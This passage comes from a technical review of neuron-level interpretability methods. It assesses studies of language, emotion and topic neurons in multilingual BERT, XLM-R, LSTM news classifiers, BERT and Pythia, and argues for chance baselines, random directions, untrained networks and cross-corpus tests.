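An emotion classifier could well contain neurons that track language too. In *How Language-Dependent is Emotion Detection?*, De Bruyne, Singh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned multilingual BERT on Facebook posts in seven languages and tested how well a classifier could identify the language of web texts from the model's output. Macro-F1 was 0.9992 before fine-tuning and still 0.9161 afterwards. In their plots the languages moved closer together during training, but Chinese stayed more or less apart. So the activations still contained much information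 about language, although this doesn't show that the emotion classifier used it. The standardisation in the later study of XLM-R discards most of this information, so that study cannot locate it in single neurons.

Because the classifier was fine-tuned only on English, it could not learn at that stage to predict an emotion from the language of a text. Differences between Arabic and Dutch must therefore come from pretraining, from how well the English emotion features carry over, or from the analysis texts. However, the analysis did not include English, so a neuron that responds to anger in both English and Arabic would count as Arabic-only. Such neurons seem quite likely, since the classifier learned about anger from English tweets.

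The mix of emotions in each language matters as well. The zero point of the standardised scale is the average text in that language, which depends on how many of the texts are angry. Take a neuron whose activation is higher by $d$ on angry texts than on others, in every language, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If a share $q$ of a language's texts is angry, the neuron's standardised average for anger is

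$$\bar z = \frac{d(1-q)}{\sqrt{1+q(1-q)d^2}}.$$

With $d = 0.6$, this is 0.53 where 10% of the texts are angry and 0.40 where 30% are. If 10% of the Arabic texts are angry and 30% of those in each other language are, the neuron passes the threshold only in Arabic, even though it responds to anger identically in every language. De Bruyne and colleagues had guarded against a related problem by giving all seven languages the same number of posts for each emotion. Singh and colleagues don't report the shares or any such balancing.

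They also do not describe the texts as parallel. Maladry and colleagues collected the EXALT tweets separately for each language by searching for very common words, and excluded 2019–2021 so that the pandemic would not dominate. This avoids the bias of searching for topics or emotion words, but people may still tweet about different things in each language. If sad tweets in one language are often about illness and in another about football, a neuron that responds to illness will look like a sadness neuron for the first language only. The 2024 collection covers Dutch, English, French, Russian and Spanish, so its documentation does not cover how the Arabic, Japanese and Slovene texts were gathered.

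Singh and colleagues also infer from neurons' variances that the network spreads joy over many neurons and concentrates sadness in a few. In their separate plots for each emotion, many neurons had moderately high variance for joy, while a few had very high variance for sadness. These plots can't show the variance of a neuron's averages across the six labels, because that is a single number for each neuron. They probably show how much the neuron varies among texts with the same label. If so, a neuron with high variance for sadness responds differently to different sad texts, whereas a sadness detector would be expected to respond to them similarly.

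### How many neurons would pass by chance

Singh and colleagues do not compare their counts with a null, such as the counts after shuffling the labels. Some neurons will exceed 0.5 in exactly one language even if none of them has anything to do with emotion. For a rough idea of the size of this effect, treat each neuron's four values as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A single draw exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.309, so

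$$P(\text{exactly one}) = 4 \times 0.309 \times 0.691^3 \approx 0.41, \qquad P(\text{all four}) = 0.309^4 \approx 0.01.$$

A network with no emotion neurons at all would then appear to have 41% monolingual and 1% polyglot neurons.

This is only an illustration and not the study's own null. Averages over many texts vary less than single scores, and the averages in the study correlate strongly between languages. The first difference is easy to include. If an emotion has $n$ texts in each language and a neuron is unrelated to it, the neuron's average has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$:

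| Texts per emotion and language | Above 0.5 in one given language | Exactly one of four | Expected among 768 neurons | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 41% | 313 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 35% | 265 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 19% | 147 | 0.001% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 5% | 37 | almost 0 |
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1 | almost 0 |

Chance could therefore produce many monolingual neurons for an emotion with about ten texts per language, and practically none for an emotion with fifty. The paper does not report how many texts each emotion had in each language. LT3 Ghent University's *Dataset Card for EXALT-v1* lists about 500 test tweets for each of its five languages. That would be enough if the emotions were equally common, but fear was by far the rarest label in the competition data. It was rarer still in the Facebook posts that De Bruyne and colleagues used, with 8 of the 1,491 in each language.

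The polyglot neurons come out of this calculation much better. Even with five texts per emotion, an unrelated neuron would almost never pass in all four languages, so a share of 15% is hard to explain as a chance pattern. It could still partly reflect topics that go with an emotion everywhere, such as illness with sadness. The comparison between emotions is less secure. A rare emotion has a small $q$ in the formula above, which moves its average further from zero in every language, so fear may have many polyglot neurons partly because it is rare. (The XLM-R baseline in the 2024 competition was also worst at fear, with an F1 of 0.25, although those were other languages.)

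Shuffling the emotion labels within each language would give a better null. One could also split the Arabic texts at random into two halves and treat them as two languages. Any neuron specific to one half would then reflect only noise.

The strong correlations are also hard to reconcile with so many monolingual neurons. If the averages in Japanese and Dutch were normally distributed and equally spread out, a rank correlation of 0.90 would allow at most about 7% of the neurons, or 53 of 768, to be above a common threshold in Japanese and below it in Dutch. Singh and colleagues counted 98 Japanese-only neurons. The count may combine several emotions, or the averages may be more spread out in Japanese. A difference in spread doesn't affect a rank correlation, but it can change which neurons pass a fixed threshold. If every Japanese average were 1.5 times the Dutch one, the correlation would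 be 1, but a neuron at 0.4 in Dutch would be at 0.6 in Japanese and could count as Japanese-only. That would only be a difference in the size of the response, which is much less interesting than a separate set of neurons for each language.

An earlier study of the same encoder, *The Emergence of Semantic Units in Massively Multilingual Models* (de Varda and Marelli, 2024), compared the overlap in neurons between languages with chance. De Varda and Marelli used pretrained XLM-R and multilingual BERT without fine-tuning, so their results concern the encoders and not a classifier. In each of 13 languages, they trained a linear probe to predict how pleasant or how exciting people find a word, from the activations on that word in Wikipedia sentences. They then took the 100 neurons with the largest weights in one layer. Two random sets of 100 neurons out of 768 would share about 13. For pleasantness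 in XLM-R, 77 of the 78 pairs of languages shared more than that, 66 of them significantly more. In multilingual BERT, 62 pairs shared more than expected by chance, but the difference was significant for only 13 pairs.

They then tested eight of the most widely shared neurons on Finnish, which had not been used to select them. Six of the eight predicted the Finnish ratings significantly, and five did better than the average of 100 random neurons from the same layers. But the random neurons also did better than chance. Information about emotion was spread widely across these layers, so a neuron is not special just because it carries some of it. The same may well be true of the later emotion classifier, where fine-tuning could spread emotion information further.

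Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they studied few languages, tested only emotion classification, and ran no causal tests such as ablation. They suggest also testing sentiment and topic classification to find out how far the activation patterns depend on the task. Without ablation, it is unknown whether even the polyglot neurons contribute to the predicted emotion.

### Concepts in a news classifier

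Das and colleagues asked a similar question about topics. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time and updates an internal state after each one. The training data came from AG News, a collection of English news items in four classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Each class has 30,000 training and 1,900 test texts, and the LSTM classified 90% of the test texts correctly. They analysed the last dense layer, whose 64 neurons feed the class scores. Each neuron's activation is zero or positive, because the layer sets negative values to zero.

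To name a neuron, the researchers ran all 7,600 test texts through the network and found the neuron's highest activation. Texts that reached at least 80% of this maximum formed its positive set, and texts at or below 20% formed its negative set. The researchers then used TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in a given text and rare across the collection, to find characteristic words in the positive set. They dropped words that were also common in the negative set and looked up the most common noun sense of each remaining word in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

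The resulting labels included "iraq, gaza_strip, baghdad" and "software, code, internet". Two neurons received the label "oil, lipid, monetary_value". Oil is a lipid in the dictionary sense, but a news classifier probably reacts to stories about oil prices, so "lipid" seems to come from the lookup rather than from the network.

The researchers excluded eleven neurons because they were never active or their words had no noun sense in WordNet. For each of the other 53, GPT-4 wrote 20 sentences that contained the neuron's concepts and 20 that did not. The researchers used half of each set in a first round and kept the rest for a second. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the target sentences activated the neuron above 80% of its earlier maximum. They report that 31 neurons passed the first round, but the appendix table lists 32. In the second round, 25 passed again.

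Testing on new sentences in the second round is a strength of this design. A neuron that got its label by chance from the first test texts would probably fail on the new sentences, so the second round gives some protection against double dipping (selecting and testing neurons on the same data). The new sentences also differ in form from the news items, some of which open with the name of a news agency, so a neuron that responded only to such an opening should fail too.

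The statistics are less convincing because some of them contradict each other. Das and colleagues compared the activations on target and non-target sentences with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to rank above those in the other. They report $p < 0.05$ for 23 of the 25 neurons. For 20 neurons, the test statistic is $z = -3.7796$, the most extreme value possible with ten sentences in each group, which requires every target sentence to activate the neuron more strongly than any non-target sentence. But for neuron 1, they also report that 80% of target sentences and 10% of non-target sentences exceeded the activation cut-off. At least one non-target sentence must then have activated the neuron more strongly than two target sentences, which contradicts the test result. The same problem affects 15 of the 25 rows, so either the percentages or the test results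 must be wrong, or they describe different data.

The percentages alone still give some evidence. If 8 of 10 target sentences and 1 of 10 others activate a neuron, Fisher's exact test, which uses only these counts, gives $p \approx 0.005$. With 9 of 10 against 1 of 10, $p \approx 0.001$. Only the second result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 31 neurons.

Work on larger models shows how much it matters to compare several groups of texts. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ranked the neurons of GPT-2, a general language model, by how strongly texts of each class activated them. On a set of positive and negative film reviews, the top 30% of neurons for the two classes overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected for random sets. On AG News, some neurons were among the top 5% for all four classes. One of these, neuron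 675, was highly active on news in general, but its activations had almost the same distribution for every class and were therefore very poor at separating them. The activations of another, neuron 480, were partly separable by class. Someone who looked only at Sports texts could have called either one a sports neuron. Das and colleagues largely avoid this error by also checking sentences without the concept, but their criterion for confirming a label doesn't limit how many of these sentences may activate the neuron. One "company, institution" neuron passed even though it was active on 40% of the other sentences, compared with 80% of the target sentences.

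### Topic or class

The 25 labels that passed both rounds closely match the four news classes. Seven refer to Iraq and Gaza (World), seven to games, leagues and similar terms (Sports), eight to software or space (Sci/Tech), and three to companies (Business). Das and colleagues themselves connect neuron 55, labelled "software, code, internet", to the Sci/Tech class.

Neuron 1 may respond to the Middle East or to anything in the World class, and the naming procedure would give the same result in both cases. The sample texts date from 2004, when Iraq and Gaza were constantly in the news. If a neuron were equally active on all World texts, the most characteristic words in its positive set would still be "Iraq" and "Baghdad". Seven neurons received nearly the same label, which also fits the class explanation rather well. Training rewarded this layer for separating four classes, so separating Iraq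 from other foreign news would have brought little benefit.

GPT-4's sentences do not settle the question, because Das and colleagues required them only to contain or lack the concept. A sentence about a bombing in Baghdad contains the concept and also belongs in World. A sentence without the concept could belong to any class, and the study does not report how many came from World. The informative sentences are those in which concept and class disagree:

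| Sentence about | Neuron for the Middle East | Neuron for the World class |
|---|---|---|
| A bombing in Baghdad | active | active |
| An election in Brazil | inactive | active |
| An Iraqi football team's victory | active | inactive |
| A new computer program | inactive | inactive |

If someone tested neuron 1 with twenty sentences of each kind, the middle two rows would show which description fits better. A neuron active only on the first row would combine topic and class, like the earlier unit that was active only on sports texts in one language.

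The "company" neurons may be weaker because companies appear in more than one AG News class. All three neurons were active on 30–40% of the sentences without the concept, and two showed no significant difference in the Mann–Whitney test. Among the sample texts, an item about Hewlett-Packard's security software is in Sci/Tech, and one that mentions a downgrade of Cisco's shares is in Business. Company names alone therefore can't identify Business news, and "company" would be a poor description of a neuron that helps to do so.

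The existing data could also show whether neuron 1 follows the annotated class or the predicted class, because the LSTM, with 90% accuracy, misclassified about 760 test texts. If the neuron is active on Business texts that the LSTM mistook for World, it follows the prediction more closely. This would be unsurprising in the last dense layer, where the class scores are weighted sums of the 64 activations, so a neuron with a large positive weight for World helps cause these errors. It would be fairer to test an earlier layer, or to train a second classifier on the same articles with different classes, such as regions instead of sections. If the first classifier has a neuron for the Middle East, the second should have a similar one, but there would be no reason to expect a neuron for World in the second.

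## Repeating the analysis on other corpora

Running the same network on different texts takes much less compute than training a second classifier. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this approach with BERT in 2021, and later papers often cite their study as a warning against naming a neuron based on one corpus. They used the pretrained English encoder without fine-tuning, so their results don't come from a classifier.

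### Neuron 221

The study used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset (QNLI), 203,736 from a random part of Wikipedia, and 198,085 from online novels. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the last layer's 768 output activations at the marker in front of the text, which a classification layer normally takes as input. They then sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation and read the ten sentences with the highest values.

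In the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. In the Wikipedia passages, they described dated events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters pulling a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each theme is clear enough that someone who had seen only one corpus would have little reason to doubt it.

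These themes do not strictly contradict each other, because every corpus has ten top-ranked sentences, even if it barely activates the neuron. The novels probably contain few questions about songs, so if neuron 221 detected such questions, the top ten sentences from the novels might share some unrelated property. The activation levels therefore matter as much as the themes. Across all neurons and pairs of corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of cases. Where they overlap and the themes differ, sentences of different kinds produce similar activations, and neither theme fully describes the neuron. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus activates the neuron more strongly than any sentence in the other, but the second corpus may lack the kind of text the neuron detects.

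### Patterns in random directions

Annotators found such patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons. They knew which corpus each set of ten sentences came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones. A set had a pattern if at least three of its sentences shared a subject, word or form.

| Ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Sentences fitting the pattern, on average |
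|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8% | 6.80 |
| Highest for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 18% | 6.89 |
| Drawn at random | 4 of 29 (14%) | 38% | 5.05 |

A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 coordinates, and training does not particularly favour it. With samples this small, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points either way. Similar rates are roughly what we would expect at this position, though, because the summary vector has no privileged basis. Neurons inside the feed-forward blocks might do better than random directions.

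This baseline can expose chance patterns that a shuffled-label test misses. Suppose the average Arabic text and the average Dutch text differ by one standard deviation in a typical coordinate, and the coordinates vary independently within each language. A random direction then separates the two averages by about one standard deviation, and roughly a third of random directions separate them by more. With 1,000 texts per language, shuffled labels would practically never produce such a gap, so these directions would all pass the test. Their association with Arabic is real and would reappear in a fresh sample, but it isn't a reason to single out any of them. A claim that individual *neurons* specialise in Arabic requires those neurons to do better than random directions under the same score and cut-off.

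Bolukbasi and colleagues also found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. This figure is harder to interpret, because the annotation counts for the separate corpora add up to only 25 sets, and it is unclear how many neurons the average covers. Two annotators can also find different patterns in the same ten sentences, which would raise the average even if the corpus stayed the same. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets.

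### Why the themes change

Such differences between annotators are probably the least important of the three causes the researchers propose. The other two are the corpora themselves and the way BERT arranges sentences in its activation space.

Each corpus occupies its own region of activation space, and a linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which of the four corpora a sentence came from. The regions end in different places, so the Quora sentences farthest along a given direction differ in kind from the sentences farthest along it in the novels.

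That explains why the themes differ, but not why there is a theme at all. The proposed reason is that the ten sentences at an edge are often close neighbours. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar each top sentence was to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space, and how similar the top sentences were to each other. If the theme comes from a cluster of neighbours, the two sets of similarities should have overlapping distributions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without ($p = 0.0004$). The difference supports the explanation, although both overlaps are tiny and only two of the four corpora show a significant difference on their own.

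A few unusual sentences also take up many of the top places. On Quora, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. One question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and a question asking for similar songs was in the top ten for 40. The song theme of neuron 221 may therefore have little to do with the neuron itself. Outliers only partly explain why themes differ between corpora, because the themes still changed after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

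From these results they distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, a move along it leads to more and more sentences with the concept.
- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but the direction has this meaning only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- A **local concept** is a cluster of similar sentences. No direction leads steadily towards more of them.

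A unit that separates Arabic from Dutch in tweets but not in news reports would be dataset-level. Calling it an Arabic unit would be correct for the tweets but wrong as a claim about Arabic in general.

The top ten sentences are a poor guide to whether a direction represents a global concept or only a local cluster. They can share a clear theme because they come from the same local cluster, even when there is no global concept. A reader can also miss global concepts that are there. If a direction mixes ten of them, for example, each of the top ten sentences might show a different one, and the reader would see no pattern.

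### Words that become steadily more or less frequent

A better test for global concepts uses the whole range of activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, split it into five equal groups, and counted how often a given token appeared in each. The relationship is monotonic if the count rises at every step or falls at every step. Five values in random order are monotonic with probability $2/5! \approx 1.7\%$. The test covered 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus, which gives about 703,000 neuron-token pairs.

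In a single corpus, between 22.7% (QNLI) and 29.6% (Wikipedia) of the pairs were monotonic. The share that were monotonic in both the novels and QNLI was 7.4%. If the two corpora were independent, this share would be $0.270 \times 0.227 \approx 6.1\%$, so there seems to be hardly any agreement beyond chance.

However, the joint figure apparently includes pairs that go in opposite directions. Only 3.0% rise in both corpora and 2.9% fall in both, which adds up to 5.9%. The remaining 1.5% must then rise in one and fall in the other. Separating the two cases gives a different picture:

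| Corpora | Same direction | If independent | Opposite or mixed | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels and QNLI | 5.9% | 3.1% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Novels and Quora | 7.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| QNLI and Wikipedia | 10.7% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| All four | 1.6% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Agreement between the novels and QNLI is about twice as common as independence predicts, and disagreement is about half as common. Comparing agreement with disagreement is more informative than the joint figure, because differences in word frequency alone would push the joint figure above 6.1%. Frequent words have less noisy counts than rare ones, so they pass the test in several corpora more easily, but this would raise agreement and disagreement equally.

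Some of BERT's neurons track the same words in all four corpora. Agreement across all four is about 25 times as common as it would be if the corpora were independent. But these cases are a small minority of the relationships that appear in a single corpus. Of the pairs that are monotonic in the novels, 22% are monotonic in the same direction in QNLI, and only 6% are in all three other corpora.

A concept can fail this test without being dataset-level, because the test is strict and the counts are noisy. Only 47% of the monotonic pairs in QNLI recur in the Wikipedia sample, even though both corpora consist of Wikipedia text. The tokens that pass most often in all four corpora are mainly grammatical, such as "can" (120 neurons), "is" (99) and "was" (97), although "god" (76) is also among them. A neuron that tracks "was" could easily be mistaken for a history neuron.

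Four corpora still cover only a small part of what can activate a neuron. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) computed artificial input vectors that activate single BERT neurons as strongly as possible. Across 924 neurons, these vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron produced an average of 1.28, about 3% as much. They conclude that naming a neuron after a word misses most of what it encodes. But the artificial vectors resemble no real word, so BERT never receives them in normal use. They also replaced only one word, and whole sentences may activate a neuron more strongly. The 3% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether a name is accurate for real text.

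### Testing a written explanation on new sentences

A researcher can also describe what a neuron is supposed to respond to and then look for sentences that disprove the description. Huang, Geiger and colleagues did this for GPT-2 XL, a general language model, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). In an earlier project, GPT-4 had written explanations for about 300,000 of the model's neurons, each with a score for how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8.

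For each explanation, another model listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation should cover and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered it. On average, 64% of the listed phrases activated the neuron (precision) and the explanations covered 50% of the text that activated it (recall), giving an F1 of 0.56. A neuron described as responding to four-digit years was active on "1959" in one sentence but not on "2003" in another. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real explanations did contain information, but much less than their scores implied.

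The scores were misleading because they came from only ten text samples, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the random samples contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the probability is $1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$, so the explanation nearly always keeps a perfect score although half of it is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) similarly finds that a correlation over top and random samples fails one of its sanity checks, while F1 passes. It also recommends confirming explanations on several datasets.

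Random neurons are a useful baseline here too. Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a sentence contained a given concept. A probe using one neuron with a matching explanation had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.29 for one random neuron. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. A group of 16 "number neurons" may therefore predict numbers well, but only slightly better than 16 random neurons from the same layer. In most tasks that tested influence on the output, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random ones.

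More recent work applies tests on new text to sparse-autoencoder features. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 examples that activated a feature, but no description of the feature, and asked for ten similar texts. They then measured how many of the new texts activated it. Of 1,347 features in the general language model Gemma 2 that had seemed highly interpretable, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitation of the examples did not explain the failures, since people who didn't know where the texts came from judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of those that activated it.

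Most of the interpretable features passed, but the study had already excluded about four fifths of the original sample, partly because rare features had too few examples. Passing also shows only that a feature is consistent. If all 15 examples are Arabic news reports about football, the new texts will probably be the same, so a feature for Arabic, news reports or football would pass.

### Networks that have learned nothing

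Random directions show what an arbitrary part of a trained network looks like. Repeating the search on a copy of the network with random weights can help show whether a unit reflects anything the network learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia general language models and on randomised copies of them. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used it to tell correctly highlighted words from wrongly highlighted ones. The language model did this about equally well for the trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer networks had also found a clear difference.

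A random network can produce such features because it still receives real text. Every occurrence of a word starts from the same vector, even if that vector is arbitrary, so a feature can detect that word. When Heap and colleagues replaced the vector with fresh noise at every occurrence, the explanations' scores fell to about chance level. Features from random networks also mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not prove that an autoencoder has learned something from a trained network.

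Finding what many different words have in common is a harder test than picking out one word. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) record only whether each coordinate is positive or negative, and look for coordinates whose sign is consistent across 50 tokens from one category, such as animals. All 175 categories beat a baseline of random token sets in three of the four trained language models they tested, as did all 171 categories that the fourth model's vocabulary allowed. Beating this baseline shows that the categories are more consistent than chance, but not that the consistency comes from training.

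Training probably matters for features that cover a whole category, since 50 different animal names should have little in common in a random network, but a feature for a single word needs no training. A multilingual encoder should therefore have some "Arabic" units before any training, because a feature for one common Arabic word is active in almost no other language and gets a very low LAPE. Units that respond to whole texts may be just as easy to find in an untrained encoder, because attention mixes the vectors of a text's tokens even with random weights, and texts in one language share many frequent tokens. A count of language-specific units is therefore hard to interpret without the count for a randomised copy of the same encoder.

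Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One of their tests picks the single feature that best separates texts with and without a property. The properties include language and news topic, so the test resembles a search for language-specific or topic-specific units. In one setting, an autoencoder whose feature directions stayed at their random starting values reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. Guessing would give 0.50. They attribute this result to chance, because some of the tens of thousands of features will match almost any property. The accuracy is an average over five kinds of tasks, so it doesn't show the accuracy for language alone.

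The random autoencoders did not match the trained ones on every measure. The version that came closest overall could still learn, because each direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random start. With the directions fixed, one type of autoencoder reproduced 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% after full training. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and not of sparse autoencoders in general.

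### Confounds that both corpora share

A finding that holds in a second corpus, and beats random directions and an untrained network, can still have the wrong name. Take the sport unit from the earlier example, which is active on 90% of sport texts and 10% of politics texts in both languages. In any corpus, the difference between its activation rates in languages A and B is

$$D = L + (s_A - s_B)\,T,$$

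where $L$ is the effect of language, $T$ is the effect of topic, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the shares of sport texts in each language. For this unit, $L = 0$ and $T = 0.8$. In the original corpus, 80% of A's texts and 20% of B's were about sport, so $D = 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. If a second corpus has 70% and 30%, $D$ is 0.32, and the unit again looks specific to A. A corpus with 30% and 70% gives $-0.32$ and exposes the error. One corpus with a different imbalance is worth more than ten with the same one.

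Statistical guarantees don't remove this problem. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), which deals mainly with image networks, derives limits on how far a neuron's measured match with a concept can be from its true value. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 candidate concepts, its formula for accuracy gives a margin of about 2.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. But the true value here is the value in the population the examples came from. The paper's example of a wrong explanation is a neuron that supposedly detects cloudy areas in chest X-rays but really responds to a hospital's markings. If the two always occur together in that population, testing more X-rays from it narrows the margin without revealing the mistake.

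*Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability research should study how networks change during training, therefore asks for controlled changes in the data that keep the supposed mechanism intact and break the competing shortcuts. A second corpus can do this for topic or source, if somebody has thought of the confound and a suitable corpus exists. It is nearly useless for script, because Arabic texts use the Arabic alphabet in tweets, novels and encyclopaedias, and Dutch texts almost never do. In the equation above, $s_A - s_B$ would be close to 1 in every ordinary corpus, so only the sum $L + T$ could be measured. Separating $L$ from $T$ requires Arabic in another script.

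## Searching with labelled text for language and source neurons

Bolukbasi and colleagues started from a neuron, such as BERT's neuron 221, and read sentences to find out what it responds to. A researcher can also start from a label, such as "French", and look for the neuron that predicts it best. This requires labelled texts, and the result can be no more specific than the contrast between the groups of texts.

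Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues ran such a search in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These are general language models that predict the next token, not classifiers. The labels covered more than 100 properties, including the language of a text, its source, and the sport of an athlete it names.

### A probe limited to a few neurons

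An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every neuron in a layer. A sparse probe may use at most $k$ of them. It answers "yes" if

$$b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j > 0, \qquad |S| \le k,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $S$ is the chosen set. With $k = 1$, the probe is just one neuron with a cut-off. Such a probe has almost no capacity to memorise its training examples, which was the worry behind control tasks. A neuron can still win the search by luck, so Gurnee and colleagues scored every probe on texts they had held back.

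Choosing $S$ is the hard part, because a layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, which makes about 2.1 million pairs and more than $10^{21}$ sets of eight. The simplest shortcut is to rank neurons by difference in average activation, which Antverg and Belinkov also tried.

For single neurons, this ranking gave an average F1 of 0.832, and a much slower method designed to find the best possible set gave 0.831. The slower method considered only the 50 neurons with the largest difference, which makes the agreement less impressive.

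One random neuron had an average F1 of 0.573. That is high, since a probe that always answers "yes" would score only 0.2 for a language that makes up a ninth of the texts. The score is high partly because the average uses the best layer for each model and property, so the "random" neuron is really the best of 6 to 32. With eight neurons, the gap between searched and random neurons narrows to 0.890 against 0.755, so the search helps most when choosing a single neuron.

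Gurnee and colleagues searched only the outputs of the nonlinear function inside each feed-forward block, because this function encourages properties to line up with individual coordinates. In the early layers of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the 50 neurons that best recognised a compound such as "social security" did better than the 50 best random mixtures of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* supports the choice with a newer model, Llama 3.1. Explaining how that model matches verbs to their subjects took about a hundredth as many of these inner neurons as coordinates of the blocks' output. The emotion classifier's 768 "neurons" were coordinates of a layer's output, so the Pythia results may not carry over to them.

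### What the labelled texts hold fixed

For the language and source labels, the researchers cut stretches of 512 tokens from longer documents and averaged each neuron's activation over the stretch. They used three collections, which control for very different things:

| Label | Texts | Roughly the same in every group | May vary with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine natural languages | 28,084 stretches of European Parliament proceedings (Europarl) | genre, topic | speaker's country; script, for Greek |
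| Nine programming languages | 5,397 files from GitHub | website | purpose of the program, amount of plain text |
| Nine sources | 8,413 stretches from the Pile, a large collection of training text | very little | topic, format, wording |

Europarl is the best of the three for separating language from topic. Its proceedings cover similar business in every language, so a neuron for farming is unlikely to be mistaken for a French neuron. Eight of the nine languages use the Latin alphabet, so script can't distinguish French from the other seven, but a "Greek neuron" found by this search could be responding only to the Greek alphabet.

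Gurnee and colleagues warn that because all these texts are similar in style and topic, their probes could be picking up a style or topic instead of a language. A style that all nine languages share can't separate French from Spanish, so it can't fully explain a high score. But a neuron could respond only to French in a parliamentary style, much as the earlier A-sport unit required both a language and a topic. Such a neuron would score perfectly on Europarl, and detecting the problem would require testing it on French from other sources, such as recipes or chat messages.

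Many programming languages share keywords, so a neuron's response to the same word can be compared across languages. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other languages, so the word alone can't explain its activity. The neuron might still be responding to some other difference in Go programs, such as the jobs people use Go for. However, many of the study's code neurons are inactive inside comments, which are usually about the same job as the surrounding code. A neuron that responded to the program's purpose should stay active there, so a response to the code itself seems more likely.

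The third collection is the weakest because its sources, which include patents, medical abstracts, court opinions, e-mails and Wikipedia, differ in nearly everything at once. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active on documents from the US Patent Office, but it could be responding to the technical subject, the legal phrasing, the layout, or some mixture. To separate these, one would need a patent and an encyclopaedia article about the same machine, or a patent claim quoted in a judge's opinion. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to recognise patents, but it matters a great deal if the same neuron appears in a classifier and somebody labels it "technology".

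Topic labels can go wrong in the same way. In a set of athletes' names from five sports, the search found a neuron for each sport. The researchers then computed each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. Most responded to their sport in general, but the ice hockey neuron appeared to respond to Canada. Presumably most of the Canadians in the set were hockey players, so the labels did not separate the country from the sport.

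### The French neuron

A neuron selected by its average activation over whole stretches of text could predict the language well even if it responded only to French nouns. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recorded the activation of their French neurons at every token. The neurons were active on French tokens in general and inactive on almost all others. The exceptions were French names and other tokens strongly associated with France that appeared in texts in other languages.

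Those exceptions may mean that the neuron responds to French-looking words wherever they appear, or that it responds partly to France as a subject. English sentences about France without any French names, and French surnames in stories about other countries, would help distinguish the two. The difference would matter in a multilingual news classifier, because a neuron of the second kind would encode both the language of an article and part of its topic.

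The researchers also ablated single neurons by fixing them at zero, and measured the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Losses in other contexts hardly changed.

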